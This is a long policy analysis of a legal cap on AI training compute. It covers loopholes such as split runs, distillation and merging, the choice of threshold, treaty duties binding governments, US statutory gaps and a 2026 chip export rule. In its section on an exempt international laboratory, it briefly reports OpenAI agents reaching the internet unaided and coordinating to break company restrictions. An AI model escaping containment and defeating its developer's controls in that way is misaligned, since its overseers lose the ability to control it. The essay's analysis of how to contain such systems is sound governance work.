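A developer who starts from an existing model benefits from compute that someone else has already used. If the limit excludes that compute, a series of small, legal steps can produce a model that would have been illegal to train from scratch. But counting all of it would prohibit even minor corrections to a model that was already above the limit.

Rules on post-training can set a fixed compute threshold or one proportional to the original training compute. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have treated a covered model as a new one if someone fine-tuned it with more than 3 × 10^25 operations, according to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*. In the EU, a company that modifies someone else's model generally takes on a provider's duties if it uses more than a third of the original training compute, according to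 Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*. For DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open model trained with about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, the EU threshold would be about 10^24 FLOP, ten times what the MIRI agreement allows for post-training.

A proportion is a poor basis for a cap because it gives the largest allowance to people who modify the largest models. The fixed limit in the MIRI agreement is better. Scher and colleagues chose it because many capable models are already public, so governments can no longer stop people from using them but can still prevent major modifications.

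Their wording has a flaw, however. The limit of 10^23 FLOP applies to each post-training run, so a developer could carry out ten runs of 9 × 10^22 one after another and use nine times the limit. Runs below 10^22 need no approval at all, and nothing in the definition adds them together. A drafter could fix this with a cumulative limit: *Post-training of an existing model must not exceed 10^23 FLOP, counting all post-training in that model's history since this law took effect.*

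In distillation, a developer trains a new model to imitate the answers of a larger one. The Commission does not count the compute used to train the larger model. This makes sense for the AI Act, since the developer of a larger model above the threshold has to notify the Commission anyway. Under a cap, the same rule would let companies transfer abilities from models above the limit to new ones below it. The MIRI agreement also restricts distillation less than post-training, because it treats the imitation as a new model, which can use up to 10^24 FLOP. Its technical body could refuse to approve distillation as a training method, but only for runs above 10^22 FLOP.

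Counting all of the parent model's training compute toward a distilled model's total would be too strict. Any model distilled from DeepSeek-V3 would start at 3 × 10^24 FLOP and be illegal under a 10^24 limit, however small it was. A more practical rule would count the compute used to generate the parent's answers and require approval for distillation itself: *A developer needs approval to train a model on answers it has obtained for that purpose from a model above the limit.* The words "for that purpose" protect developers whose ordinary web data happens to contain text written by AI.

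Merging means combining the parameters of several trained models, for example by averaging them. Under the EU guidelines, the developer has to include the training compute of all the weights it combined. The definitions in the MIRI agreement have no equivalent, and a simple average may not count as a training run at all. A company could therefore train ten specialised models with 9 × 10^23 FLOP each and merge them into one that had taken nine times the limit. A cap should adopt the EU rule with one correction, since merged models often descend from the same original: *The total for a merged model is the sum of the totals for its parts, counting any shared training once.*

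Some products use several models without merging them, such as a chatbot with a separate safety filter. The Frontier Model Forum treats these as different models unless the developer trained them together. That is sensible for a safety filter, but a company could also link many specialised models, each below the limit, and sell them as a single assistant. No compute rule distinguishes the two cases well, so the regulator would need the power to treat linked models as one if keeping them separate mainly serves to avoid the limit.

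### The case for each number

Nobody knows how much training compute makes a model dangerous, as Scher and colleagues acknowledge. Each proposed limit reflects a judgement about which existing models are safe enough to serve as a benchmark, and how far below or above them to set the limit.

Scher and colleagues chose 10^24 FLOP in 2025 as a cautious limit. They did not expect models below it to be dangerous with the algorithms of the time, and it left some room for algorithms to improve. DeepSeek-V3, which was near the state of the art in August 2025, had taken three times as much compute to train. The leading models have since moved much further above the limit, and GPT-6 Astra is at nearly a thousand times the limit. Scher and colleagues cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, under which the naval powers scrapped dozens of large warships, as a precedent for setting a limit below what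 states already have. The treaty shows that governments sometimes accept such limits, but a ship's tonnage was probably a better guide to its fighting strength than training compute is to a model's abilities.

A limit of 10^24 FLOP would affect many developers besides the few largest, since between 50 and 100 models had already exceeded it by mid-2025. The monitoring level of 10^22 FLOP would also cover much smaller models. The European Commission calculated that eight widely used small models, with 0.6 to 3.8 billion parameters, took between 7.5 × 10^22 and 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP to train. One of the eight only generates images. All eight would be legal under the MIRI agreement, but each would require approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the training site and could use only listed techniques.

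Scher and colleagues defend the lower level by arguing that hobbyists would not exceed it by accident and that models of that size have so far appeared harmless. The second reason could equally support a higher level. Their better argument is that monitoring medium-sized runs would show officials whether small models were becoming more capable. They would also allow exemptions for activities such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles. This would reduce the burden on useful work, though either the United States or China could veto any exemption.

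A limit of 10^25 FLOP would permit another model like DeepSeek-V3 or GPT-3.5 but not another GPT-4. Most small companies and universities could ignore it. Its main practical advantage is that developers who sell in Europe already have to estimate whether they exceed the same figure. But the EU uses the figure only to decide which models face extra obligations, so it has provided a method of counting compute but no argument that models below the figure are safe. A developer in 2026 can also train a more capable model with 10^25 FLOP than OpenAI could in 2023, so the limit would not hold capabilities at the level of GPT-4.

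With a limit of 10^27, governments would accept everything companies have built so far and try to prevent the next increase in scale. Present users would lose almost nothing, and the limit would affect only the few developers who can afford a larger run than Astra's. Inspection would also be easier, since a violator would need 320,000 H100s to finish within 90 days. But the limit would leave no safety margin below existing models, and developers could keep improving their algorithms and train a series of better models at Astra's scale. A limit of 10^27 suits someone who considers Astra acceptable and a much larger model unacceptable, but not someone who thinks present models are already close to dangerous.

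The drafter should make this judgement openly. A sound procedure is to name the most capable model the parties would accept anyone training, then divide its training compute by the gain in algorithmic efficiency they expect before the first review. If that model took 10^25 FLOP and the parties expect algorithms to become ten times as efficient by then, the limit should be 10^24 FLOP. Parties who disagree about the limit would then know whether they disagree about the danger of a particular model or about how fast algorithms will improve.

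### Whether training compute is too poor a proxy

One objection to any limit on compute is that compute is a bad measure of danger. Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher, argued in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changes quickly, that people overestimate their ability to predict what models can do at a given scale, and that the thresholds then in use were likely to fail.

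Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler responded to this kind of criticism in *Training Compute Thresholds: Features and Functions in AI Regulation* (2024). They accepted that compute is an imperfect proxy but considered it the best available first filter, because regulators can measure it early and outsiders can verify it. They also argued that governments should not decide what precautions a model needs from compute alone, which is what a bare cap would do.

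The objection has become stronger since 2024. Erben and colleagues, including Heim, write that the link between pre-training compute and capability has weakened. They point to models that reason at length before answering, synthetic data, and training in which a model learns from its own attempts. They say their advice would probably have been different a year earlier, and that most companies have disclosed too little about their newer methods for anyone to be sure. They still regard training compute as the best measure available before deployment, but they recommend using it to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models rather than to track a fixed level of ability, which is how a cap with a fixed number uses it.

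Part of the objection applies only to laws that count pre-training alone. Reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a task and training favours the successful ones, has produced much of the recent progress, and a law can cover it by also counting post-training and the generation of data. For example, Scher and colleagues estimate 3 × 10^24 FLOP for DeepSeek-V3 and about 4 × 10^24 for DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model developed from it. The figures are rounded, but the difference between them is ten times the MIRI agreement's limit on post-training, so that limit would probably have prevented R1 if V3 had already existed when the agreement took effect.

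A law meant to prevent a model from being built needs a measure that officials can check beforehand, and compute is one of the few available. Scher and colleagues, who support a cap, would prefer to limit capabilities directly, but a regulator would then have to wait for test results from a finished model, which someone might already have stolen or released. The Frontier Model Forum also prefers capability thresholds in principle but accepts compute until better measures are ready.

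The cap still prohibits some large models that would have been harmless, though exemptions can correct part of this. It also permits some small models that are dangerous, which is harder to correct. Lowering the limit helps, but it places a greater burden on everyone else and makes violations harder to find. The MIRI agreement therefore also restricts research on algorithms, despite the objections this invites.

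A cap on training compute, however accurate the count, does not cover compute spent running the finished model. A company can improve the model's answers by letting it reason for longer or by running many copies at once, without adding to the training total. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* notes that the compute used to run a popular model can eventually exceed its training compute by several orders of magnitude. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that if a model could cause a catastrophe merely by running, governments would need more intrusive measures to control its use as well as its training. They conclude that a cap has to take effect before anyone trains such a model. Once such a model exists, a limit on training can stop its successors, but the model itself would need separate controls.

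## Binding governments to the same limit

A cap that applied only to companies would leave governments free to train models of any size. An army, an intelligence service or a national laboratory could buy its own chips or take over a company's. With 10,000 H100s at 40% utilisation, a defence ministry could finish a run of 10^24 FLOP, the limit in the MIRI agreement, in about three days. The cap would make such a run easier, because companies would have idle chips to rent out and researchers would be looking for work.

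Governments also have a motive to exceed a compute cap. President Trump told the UN General Assembly in September 2026 that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). A bill summarised by BillTrack50 would have the US Defense Department set up a steering committee on human-level AI to assess its military uses and write a strategy for adopting it. In 2025, Scher and colleagues thought that governments probably had no large secret AI facilities but might build them once they saw the strategic stakes. They list covert state-backed projects inside member countries and countries that never join as threats to the agreement they propose.

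A national statute can restrain a government's own agencies but not those of a rival state. Few governments will accept a limit on their armed forces unless their rivals accept it too, so applying the cap to governments requires a treaty.

### Three duties

The treaty should oblige each state not to exceed the limit itself, not to help anyone else exceed it, and to prevent everyone under its jurisdiction from exceeding it. Each duty blocks a way of evading the other two.

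If a treaty required a state to control only its own laboratories, the state could let private companies exceed the limit. International law holds a state responsible for its own organs and for people acting on its instructions, but generally not for what a company does independently. If the treaty did not also restrict assistance to other countries, a state could obey the limit at home and supply chips to an ally outside the treaty. The International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility make a state responsible for aiding another state's wrongful act, but this rule would not apply because a country that never joined the treaty does nothing wrong by training a large model.

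Miotti covers the three duties unevenly. Article II of his draft requires each state to "prohibit" the development of systems above the limit, whether civilian or military. His summary of the article describes a more direct promise, that states will not develop such systems. The difference probably would not excuse a government whose army trained such a model, because the International Court of Justice held in 2007, in Bosnia and Herzegovina's case against Serbia, that a duty to prevent genocide implies a duty not to commit it. But that ruling came fourteen years after Bosnia filed the case, and a drafter can avoid the argument by adding a sentence that makes the promise directly.

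Miotti's draft bans only the "transfer" of systems above the limit, so a state could lend another country chips, money or engineers without breaching that ban. Article XI makes each state responsible for regulating private developers under its jurisdiction whose work could threaten security, but it does not require a criminal law. States must also report suspected violations by an "individual or group" to the UN Security Council, and it is unclear whether that wording covers another government's laboratory.

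Scher and colleagues propose a limit on training that makes no exception for governments. Their coalition would also restrict exports of chips and chipmaking equipment, mainly to keep them from states outside the agreement. Anyone borrowing from the proposal should take the wording of the duties from the articles in its appendix, because the main text is not written as law.

The Chemical Weapons Convention and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) are the obvious models, but they make quite different promises.

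| Text | Not to exceed the limit, or not to have the weapon | Not to assist others | To control private actors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti's draft | Implied by the duty to prohibit civilian and military development | Covers only the transfer of systems above the limit | A duty to prohibit and regulate, with no mention of criminal law |
| Scher and colleagues, main text | A ban on training above 10^24 FLOP, with no exception for states | Export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment | Legal prohibitions, chip tracking and monitoring |
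| Chemical Weapons Convention | Express, for every party | Express, and covers help to anyone | Express, and requires criminal law |
| NPT | Express, but only for states without nuclear weapons | Nuclear-weapon states may not help other states to acquire weapons | None |

### What the Chemical Weapons Convention teaches

Article I of the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, binds the state itself. Each party undertakes "never under any circumstances" to develop, produce, acquire, keep, transfer or use chemical weapons, or to assist, encourage or induce anyone to do what the convention forbids. "Anyone" includes companies, armed groups and states outside the convention, so the article fills a gap in the general law on state responsibility.

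Article VII then requires each party to pass criminal legislation that applies the state's prohibitions to people and companies on its territory, and to extend that legislation to its nationals abroad. Each party must also designate a national authority to deal with the other parties and with the inspecting organisation in The Hague. A compute treaty should copy this structure almost unchanged, because a single prohibition would cover both companies and armies, and each country could fit the offence into its own criminal code.

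Even when a treaty requires countries to pass laws, passing them takes time, and national courts may read them narrowly. Some parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention lacked complete implementing laws decades after it took effect. In *Bond v. United States* (2014), the US Supreme Court declined to apply the American implementing law to a woman who had spread irritant chemicals on a rival's door and car, because it doubted that Congress meant the law to cover an ordinary local assault. A compute statute with a numerical limit would leave courts less room to doubt what the legislature meant to cover.

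A compute cap differs from the Chemical Weapons Convention in what it bans. The convention defines a chemical weapon largely by purpose. A factory may lawfully hold a toxic chemical for making plastics or medicines, in amounts that fit that use, but the same chemical becomes a weapon if someone intends to poison people with it. A compute cap would apply regardless of purpose, stopping a health ministry's harmless model along with an army's dangerous one. Governments will therefore ask for exceptions that rarely came up under the chemical treaty.

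AI also differs from chemical weapons in its military importance. By the 1990s the large powers had concluded that they could do without chemical weapons, and the United States finished destroying its declared stockpile in 2023. The same powers now think advanced AI could be decisive. Joining the Chemical Weapons Convention did not guarantee compliance either. Syria joined in 2013, and the convention's investigators later attributed several chemical attacks to its air force. The convention is therefore a good guide to writing the duties, but it is much weaker evidence that governments would obey them for AI.

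### What the Non-Proliferation Treaty teaches

The NPT, in force since 1970, counts a country as a nuclear-weapon state if it had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. The United States, Russia, Britain, France and China are the five that qualify. They promise not to transfer nuclear weapons to anyone or help other states acquire them, and to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. All other parties promise never to acquire the weapons and accept international inspection of their civilian nuclear material. In return, they may share in peaceful nuclear technology.

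Almost every country accepted the bargain, including many that disliked it. But it gave India a principled reason to refuse, and the states without weapons have complained for half a century that the five have not disarmed.

An AI treaty modeled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) might let the United States and China train up to 10^26 FLOP and hold everyone else to 10^24. Both governments would find that easier to sign than a single limit for all. But the NPT was meant to keep more countries from becoming nuclear powers, while a compute cap is meant to stop the most advanced developers from going further. Most of those developers are in the two countries that would get the higher limit.

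Giving some states more voting power does less damage than giving them a looser limit. Scher and colleagues would give the United States and China control of the Executive Council but hold both to the same training limit as everyone else. Smaller states may resent this, but it does not exempt the developers who matter most.

A limit that applies equally to every country would still preserve the lead of those that already have large models. Under the MIRI agreement existing models stay in use, so American companies could keep running theirs while a country without a large model could not train one to match. The NPT's cut-off date created a similar inequality, and the remedy could be similar too. Scher and colleagues suggest attracting states with security benefits and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, and Miotti's draft commits the parties to share the benefits of safe AI. A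 state deciding whether to join will want something firmer than the draft's promise to collaborate in good faith, such as guaranteed access to named models at a stated price.

The NPT has few provisions on private suppliers. The network run by the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan exploited this by having a factory in Malaysia, a party to the treaty, make centrifuge parts for Libya. In 2004, after the network came to light, the UN Security Council required all states to pass laws against helping private groups to obtain nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. A compute treaty should require states to regulate private companies from the start, particularly since these companies already own most of the relevant chips.

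### Military exclusions in European law

A compute limit that binds governments would depart from the approach of the EU's AI Act. Article 2(3) excludes AI systems marketed, put into service or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, "regardless of the type of entity" involved, so the exclusion covers private contractors as well as ministries. Article 2(6) also excludes models developed and used solely for scientific research, which could cover a state laboratory.

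The military exclusion has a constitutional basis in the Treaty on European Union, which makes national security the sole responsibility of each member state. The EU therefore could not simply delete the exclusion and impose a compute cap on the French army. France and the other members would each have to accept the limit in a treaty and apply it through national law.

The Council of Europe's convention on AI, the first binding international treaty on the subject, opened for signature in 2024 and also excludes national defence. It lets parties exempt activities that protect their national security too. Negotiators of a compute treaty could copy these exclusions, and some delegation is bound to propose one.

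An exclusion based on purpose can work in a law about how people use AI. The AI Act, for example, begins to apply if a ministry puts a military system to civilian use. Under a cap on training, the same approach would apply the law too late, after the forbidden run had taken place. A large general model has no single purpose while it trains, so a ministry could train one for "defence" and then pass it to a company.

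### "Persons", immunity and secrecy in the United States

American courts presume that the word "person" in a statute does not include the government. In *Return Mail v. United States Postal Service* (2019), the Supreme Court applied the presumption and held that the Postal Service was not a "person" entitled to challenge a patent under a particular procedure. Congress can override the presumption, but it has to show that it meant to.

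The presumption does not protect every official. In *Nardone v. United States* (1937), the Supreme Court held that a law under which "no person" could intercept and disclose private communications applied to federal agents. An official who ordered an illegal training run might therefore be liable even if the agency were not, but that possibility is too uncertain a basis for a prohibition on the armed forces.

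A statute can easily leave unclear whether it binds the government that enacted it. In the US statute that carries out the Chemical Weapons Convention, the definition of "person" names American states and foreign governments but not the federal government. The United States must still obey the convention as a treaty party, but a prosecutor could not safely assume that the criminal law covers a federal agency.

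LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* describes another example, a Senate bill on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The bill would bar any "person" from deploying such a model in interstate or foreign commerce without joining a federal testing programme. An intelligence agency could argue that it is not a person and that running a model on its own computers is not commerce.

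Sovereign immunity is a separate obstacle. Nobody can sue or fine the federal government unless Congress has clearly consented. Ohio sued the federal government over pollution from a plant that processed uranium for nuclear weapons. In 1992 the Supreme Court held that Congress had not consented to punitive fines for past violations, even though federal law required agencies to obey the pollution rules. Congress amended the hazardous waste law within months to allow such fines. A compute statute needs, from the beginning, one provision that applies the limit to agencies and another that allows courts to enforce it against them.

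Fines would still be a weak penalty, because one part of the government would pay another. A ban on spending would probably work better. Congress could forbid any agency to use public money for training above the limit, and officials who spend without authority already risk dismissal and prosecution. The ban should not list particular agencies, because others could then claim to be exempt. In the 1980s, Congress barred intelligence agencies from funding the Contra rebels in Nicaragua. National Security Council staff kept the rebels supplied with money from foreign governments and arms sales, and their defenders argued that the law did not cover the council.

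Secrecy can stop a law from being enforced against a government, even when the law applies to it. In the 1990s, workers at the Air Force base near Groom Lake, Nevada, often called Area 51, sued over the burning of hazardous waste. Although environmental law applied to the base throughout, the government claimed that the evidence was a state secret, the courts dismissed the case, and President Clinton exempted the base from disclosing its pollution records. A statute capping compute should at least let judges and legislators with security clearances see classified training records, and let employees report an illegal run to them without committing a crime.

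### Whether the Sanders–Casar bill covers agencies and contractors

The sponsors' descriptions of the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act leave unclear whether it would bind the federal government. The announcement from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office and the one-page summary by Sanders and Casar apply the ban and penalties to any "person or entity", but neither mentions federal agencies as possible developers. "Entity" is broader than "person", but a court might still want clearer evidence that Congress meant to restrict the Pentagon.

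The rest of the scheme seems designed for companies. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) describes the federal authorisation for advanced AI as a charter for companies. Roll Call similarly describes firms submitting plans before they start development. Violating entities would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", a sanction poorly suited to an army.

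Contractors are an easier case because a private company that trains a model for the military is an "entity" in the ordinary sense, and the sponsors' materials include no exemption for government work. The company might claim to share the government's immunity. In *Yearsley v. W. A. Ross Construction Co.* (1940), the Supreme Court protected a contractor that had carried out work Congress validly authorised, but a contract for training that Congress had forbidden should not qualify for that protection.

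Anyone assessing the bill should check its text for a definition of "person" or "entity" that names federal agencies, a waiver of immunity, and any exception for national security. Without the definition and the waiver, the pause would probably bind OpenAI but let the Defense Department argue that it could carry on with its own staff. When US diplomats sought the international agreements that the bill calls for, other governments would surely ask whether the pause also bound the American military.

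### The dispute over an exempt international laboratory

Some supporters of a cap would exempt one institution. In 2023 Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC), where AGI means artificial general intelligence, or roughly human-level AI. It would be a secure laboratory run jointly by its member states, and the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Its members would enforce a moratorium on everyone else and share the benefits.

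One argument for a joint laboratory is that a ban without exceptions may not last. Researchers need capable models to study how such models fail, and governments may abandon a cap if it seems to close off the technology for good. A joint laboratory would give both a lawful way to continue developing it. Since members would share the results, each would have less reason to run a secret project. Without competitors, the laboratory could also stop whenever an experiment looked dangerous.

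The objection to exempting governments is that a dangerous model is dangerous whoever trains it. Scher and colleagues list a joint global project among the alternatives they reject. They argue that nobody, including regulators and international bodies, knows how to make advanced AI reliably follow human values.

Supporters can reply that who runs the work affects how carefully it is done, even if the underlying problem stays the same. Commercial developers hurry because their rivals do. When announcing the bill, the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders recounted that in July 2026 more than 1,000 OpenAI agents got onto the internet by themselves and coordinated to break the company's restrictions. A laboratory with no product to launch could have spent longer on containment. But the episode supports the objectors too, because OpenAI had strong reasons to contain its agents and still failed.

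Safety research is a less persuasive argument for an exemption than it first appears. Under the MIRI agreement, researchers could keep studying existing models such as GPT-6 Astra, including those far above the limit. They would need an exemption only to build something more capable. One reason to do so would be to have advanced AI do the safety research itself. Scher and colleagues answer that early human-level systems may be unable to solve the problem quickly, while more capable ones would have a better chance but would be riskier to create.

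Scher and colleagues warn that on the present course perhaps one to ten people would control a superintelligence. A laboratory answering to many governments would have more overseers, but it would also gather the most powerful models in one place, where a host state or a thief could seize them. International organisations usually have immunity from national courts, so the laboratory could be both exempt from the cap and beyond the reach of those courts unless its founding treaty waived that immunity.

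Miotti's draft treaty is inconsistent on this point. Article VI assigns a future agency to research highly powerful AI, but the ban in Article II exempts nobody, so the state hosting the agency would have to ban its work. The agency would also judge its own readiness, since it could lift the limit once it had compelling evidence that it could build superintelligence safely.

The Chemical Weapons Convention has a more carefully limited exception. A party may make small amounts of the most dangerous chemicals for research, medical and protective purposes, mostly at a single declared facility open to inspectors, and may never hold more than one tonne in total. Under a similar exception, an AI laboratory would have its own higher limit rather than no limit, and a separate body would approve each run.

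It would be better to leave the laboratory out of the original treaty. Scher and colleagues mention a globally monitored development project among the possible conditions for lifting restrictions, alongside years of demonstrated success in safety research. Waiting until then would mean that the evidence comes before the exemption. The drawback is that governments would have to accept a ban with no promised route to further development, and some may refuse to join.

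### A clause for the state's own bodies, and a test

The following treaty wording combines the direct prohibition and compulsory criminal law of the Chemical Weapons Convention with language for contractors and joint laboratories:

1. *No Party shall train a model above the limit, or order, fund or arrange such training by anyone else, for any purpose, including defence, intelligence and law enforcement.*
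2. *Paragraph 1 applies to every organ of the Party, every entity it owns or controls, and every laboratory or organisation it runs with others, wherever the training takes place.*
3. *No Party shall knowingly help any State or person, whether or not bound by this Treaty, to exceed the limit, including by supplying chips, computing time, money, staff, data or model parameters.*
4. *Each Party shall make it a crime for anyone on its territory, and for its nationals and companies anywhere, to exceed the limit or knowingly help others to do so. The law shall apply to officials and contractors, and neither official orders nor secrecy shall be a defence.*

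An American statute would need a companion provision: *Every federal agency, including the armed forces and intelligence agencies, is subject to this Act to the same extent as a private company. The United States waives its immunity from suit and penalties under this Act. No agency may spend money from any source on training above the limit.*

Suppose the limit is 10^24 FLOP and the defence ministry of a member state hires a foreign company to train a model with 3 × 10^24 FLOP. The company rents 10,000 H100s in a country outside the treaty and finishes in about nine days, without any soldier or official operating the chips.

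The ministry could argue that Miotti's draft obliges a state to regulate only the developers under its own jurisdiction, and that this company was not one of them. The ban on possession and use would apply to the ministry once it received the model, but by then the model would exist. Under the clause above, the ministry breaches paragraph 1 as soon as it commissions the run, because it has ordered and funded the training. The country where the chips are has not joined, so it has breached nothing, but that does not excuse the ministry. If that country had joined, it would also have to prosecute the company under paragraph 4.

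The ministry's lawyers might restructure the deal. If the ministry lent the company chips and engineers instead of paying it, paragraph 3 would apply. If it divided the work into four runs of 7.5 × 10^23 FLOP and merged the results, each run would be lawful on its own, but the merged model would exceed the limit under a rule that adds together the compute used for each part. If it founded a joint institute with an ally and had the institute sign the contract, paragraph 2 would cover the institute.

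The clause so far does not cover a deal in which the company trains the model above the limit on its own initiative, with its own money, and the ministry buys it afterwards. The ministry has not ordered, funded or arranged the training, and it is hard to show that a later purchase helped the company to exceed the limit. Companies outside the treaty would soon learn that member states' armies were willing to buy such models. The clause therefore needs a fifth paragraph: *No Party shall acquire or use a model that anyone trained above the limit after this Treaty entered into force.* The cut-off date lets Parties keep using existing models.

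## Turning the limit into duties on companies

A government that has accepted a limit still has to make companies obey it. If its statute only banned training above the limit, the regulator would usually learn of a breach after the run had finished, when the company could already have copied or sold the model. The statute therefore also needs to impose duties on developers that begin before training, and duties on chip owners that let the regulator check what developers report.

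No country has such a regime for training. The closest working example is a US export rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 and requires chip sellers and foreign data centres to find out who is renting large amounts of computing power.

### Who is liable

A large training run can involve a developer that plans it, a cloud provider that rents out computing time, a separate owner of the chips, and officers who approve the budget. The law should hold each responsible for what they control.

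The developer should bear the main liability. S. 2938, the Senate bill by Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal on testing advanced AI, defines a developer as a person that "designs, codes, produces, owns, or substantially modifies" an advanced system, according to LegisLetter. The definition includes taking steps to start a training run, so liability can begin before a model exists. But "codes" could describe a single engineer, who might then face the bill's minimum fine of $1 million a day. A cap could use narrower wording: *The developer is whoever decides to start a run or directs how it proceeds. An employee who only follows instructions is not a developer.* Employees who knowingly helped to exceed the limit would instead commit a separate, lesser offence.

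A cloud provider knows how many chips a customer rents and for how long, but usually not what the customer is computing. Making it liable for every illegal run on its machines would force it to read customers' code. A fairer duty is to identify each customer, add up their chip-hours and cut off supply at the monitoring threshold unless they show a licence. A customer who rents 1,000 H100s for 30 days, for example, could perform about 10^24 FLOP at 40% utilisation. A provider cannot see what a customer rents from its competitors, so providers would have to report large customers to the regulator, which would combine the figures.

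The owner of the chips should register every covered cluster and stay responsible for it until a buyer or tenant registers it. Otherwise a company could sell its chips to a shell company and claim not to know what happened to them.

Personal liability for officers matters because a company can treat a fine as a business cost. Under the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002, chief executives of listed US companies must certify their financial reports, and an executive who wilfully certifies a false one faces up to 20 years in prison. A compute statute could similarly require a named officer to certify each declared total. Prosecutors would then not have to work out who in a large company knew about the training run.

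### From declaration to stop order

**Declaration.** The developer should declare any run above the monitoring threshold before it starts, giving the planned total compute, the upper end of the estimate, the sites, the chips and the dates. The cloud provider should file its own declaration so that the regulator can compare the two.

**Licence.** Runs between the monitoring and prohibition thresholds would need a licence that states the maximum total compute and where training may happen. Under the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* draft, a run may go ahead if the agency does not respond in time. A domestic regulator should not copy that rule, because an overworked office would approve runs by accident. The law could instead set a deadline and let the developer ask a court to order a decision if the regulator misses it. Licence conditions can also bind people other than the developer. For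 example, a rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls within the US Commerce Department, makes some chip exports to China conditional on the recipient screening its customers to prevent unauthorised remote access (Federal Register, 2026).

**Records.** Developers and providers should keep logs of chip-hours, utilisation and saved parameters while the model is in use and for several years afterwards. An American statute should let companies ask a judge to review a demand for these logs before they comply, but forbid them to delete anything during the review. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down an ordinance that made hotels hand guest records to the police on demand, because hotels had no chance to contest a demand before complying.

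**Audit.** An outside auditor should compare the logs with the declarations. The regulator should choose the auditor, even if the company pays. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen approved Enron's misleading accounts while earning more from advising Enron than from auditing it.

**Stop order.** With 100,000 H100s, a run of 10^25 FLOP takes about three days, so a regulator that first had to win a court case would usually be too late. The regulator needs the power to halt a suspicious run immediately for perhaps 14 days, after which a court should decide whether the order continues. The order should also bind the cloud provider, which can switch off the machines if the developer refuses to stop.

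**Whistleblower protection.** Employees may be the first to notice that a declaration is false. California's SB 53 protects some employees of large developers who report serious risks, mainly those whose job is to assess or manage such risks. A cap should also protect contractors and data-centre technicians, who see the chips running. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the money it collects in large cases. A similar reward would help because anyone who reports a leading developer may never work in the industry again.

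### The export rule of November 2026

The new US rule requires licences for some chip exports but does not limit the size of model that anyone may train. Suppliers need a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre if they know that it gives, or will give, companies from certain countries access to more than a stated amount of computing capacity. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), those countries are China, Russia, Iran and 19 others under US arms embargoes. The rule also covers companies from Macau.

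Before the rule, Chinese companies that could not buy the best American chips rented them, mainly in Southeast Asia. The newsletter ChinaTalk estimates that rented foreign capacity made up about a fifth of China's AI compute in November 2026. BIS also introduced a licence requirement for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, regardless of who uses them. Buyers with a US parent are exempt if the supplier reports the shipments monthly.

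The rule applies when the chips the covered companies can access have a combined Total Processing Performance ("aggregate TPP") above 12 million. It takes 758 H100s, or five racks of Nvidia's newer GB200 system, to exceed this threshold. The AI Diffusion Rule, a Biden-era scheme that the new rule formally rescinds, would have let a customer buy more than twice that amount each year without a licence.

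TPP measures speed, so it can be used to estimate how long a training run would take. At 16-bit precision, 12 million TPP is 750,000 trillion operations a second, or 7.5 × 10^17 FLOP/s. At 40% utilisation, this gives 3 × 10^17 useful operations a second, so a run of 10^24 FLOP would take 39 days and a run of 10^25 FLOP just over a year. A Chinese company could therefore rent chips and train a model above the MIRI agreement's limit without anyone needing a licence. A run of 10^27 FLOP, however, would take more than a century.

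**Linked data centres.** The threshold depends on the capacity covered companies can use, not on the size of the building. BIS adds together sites whose networks let them share work and data "as a unified whole", so an operator cannot avoid the rule by dividing its chips between two connected buildings. Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) points out that a digital link between sites is enough.

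A customer may still avoid the threshold by dividing its orders. Suppose a company rents 700 H100s from each of ten unrelated operators. It has 7,000 chips, but no operator has exceeded the threshold. The ten sites might count as linked if the customer connected them for one run, but each operator would know only about its own contract. A cap should add up computing time by customer as well as by data centre.

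**The ultimate-parent test.** The rule covers any company that is based in a listed country or has its ultimate parent there, so a Singapore subsidiary of a Beijing company counts as Chinese. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), issued in May, had already stated the same test for direct sales. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) says suppliers also have to ask about control, so a minority stake that carries real power may matter. The rule also covers a customer from elsewhere that uses the chips to train a model for a Chinese company.

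**Knowledge and customer checks.** A supplier needs a licence only if it has "knowledge" of the restricted use. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains that in export law, "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability of that use. The supplier has to obtain information about the data centre's checks on its customers, including who owns or controls them. If the data centre refuses to answer or is unable to, BIS presumes that the supplier knew, unless the supplier resolves the doubt before shipping.

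This presumption is the part of the rule most worth copying. Without it, a supplier could protect itself by not asking questions. Under a cap, a cloud provider that rented out 10,000 chips without learning who the customer was should not be able to plead ignorance either. For prison sentences, though, prosecutors should have to prove actual knowledge or recklessness, because the presumption is reasonable in licensing but too harsh in a criminal trial.

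The duties continue after delivery. Suppliers must warn recipients that a later change to the restricted use needs permission, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). BIS treats such a change as a new transfer of the chips, so the data centre's owner or operator must apply for the licence, even if it played no part in importing them.

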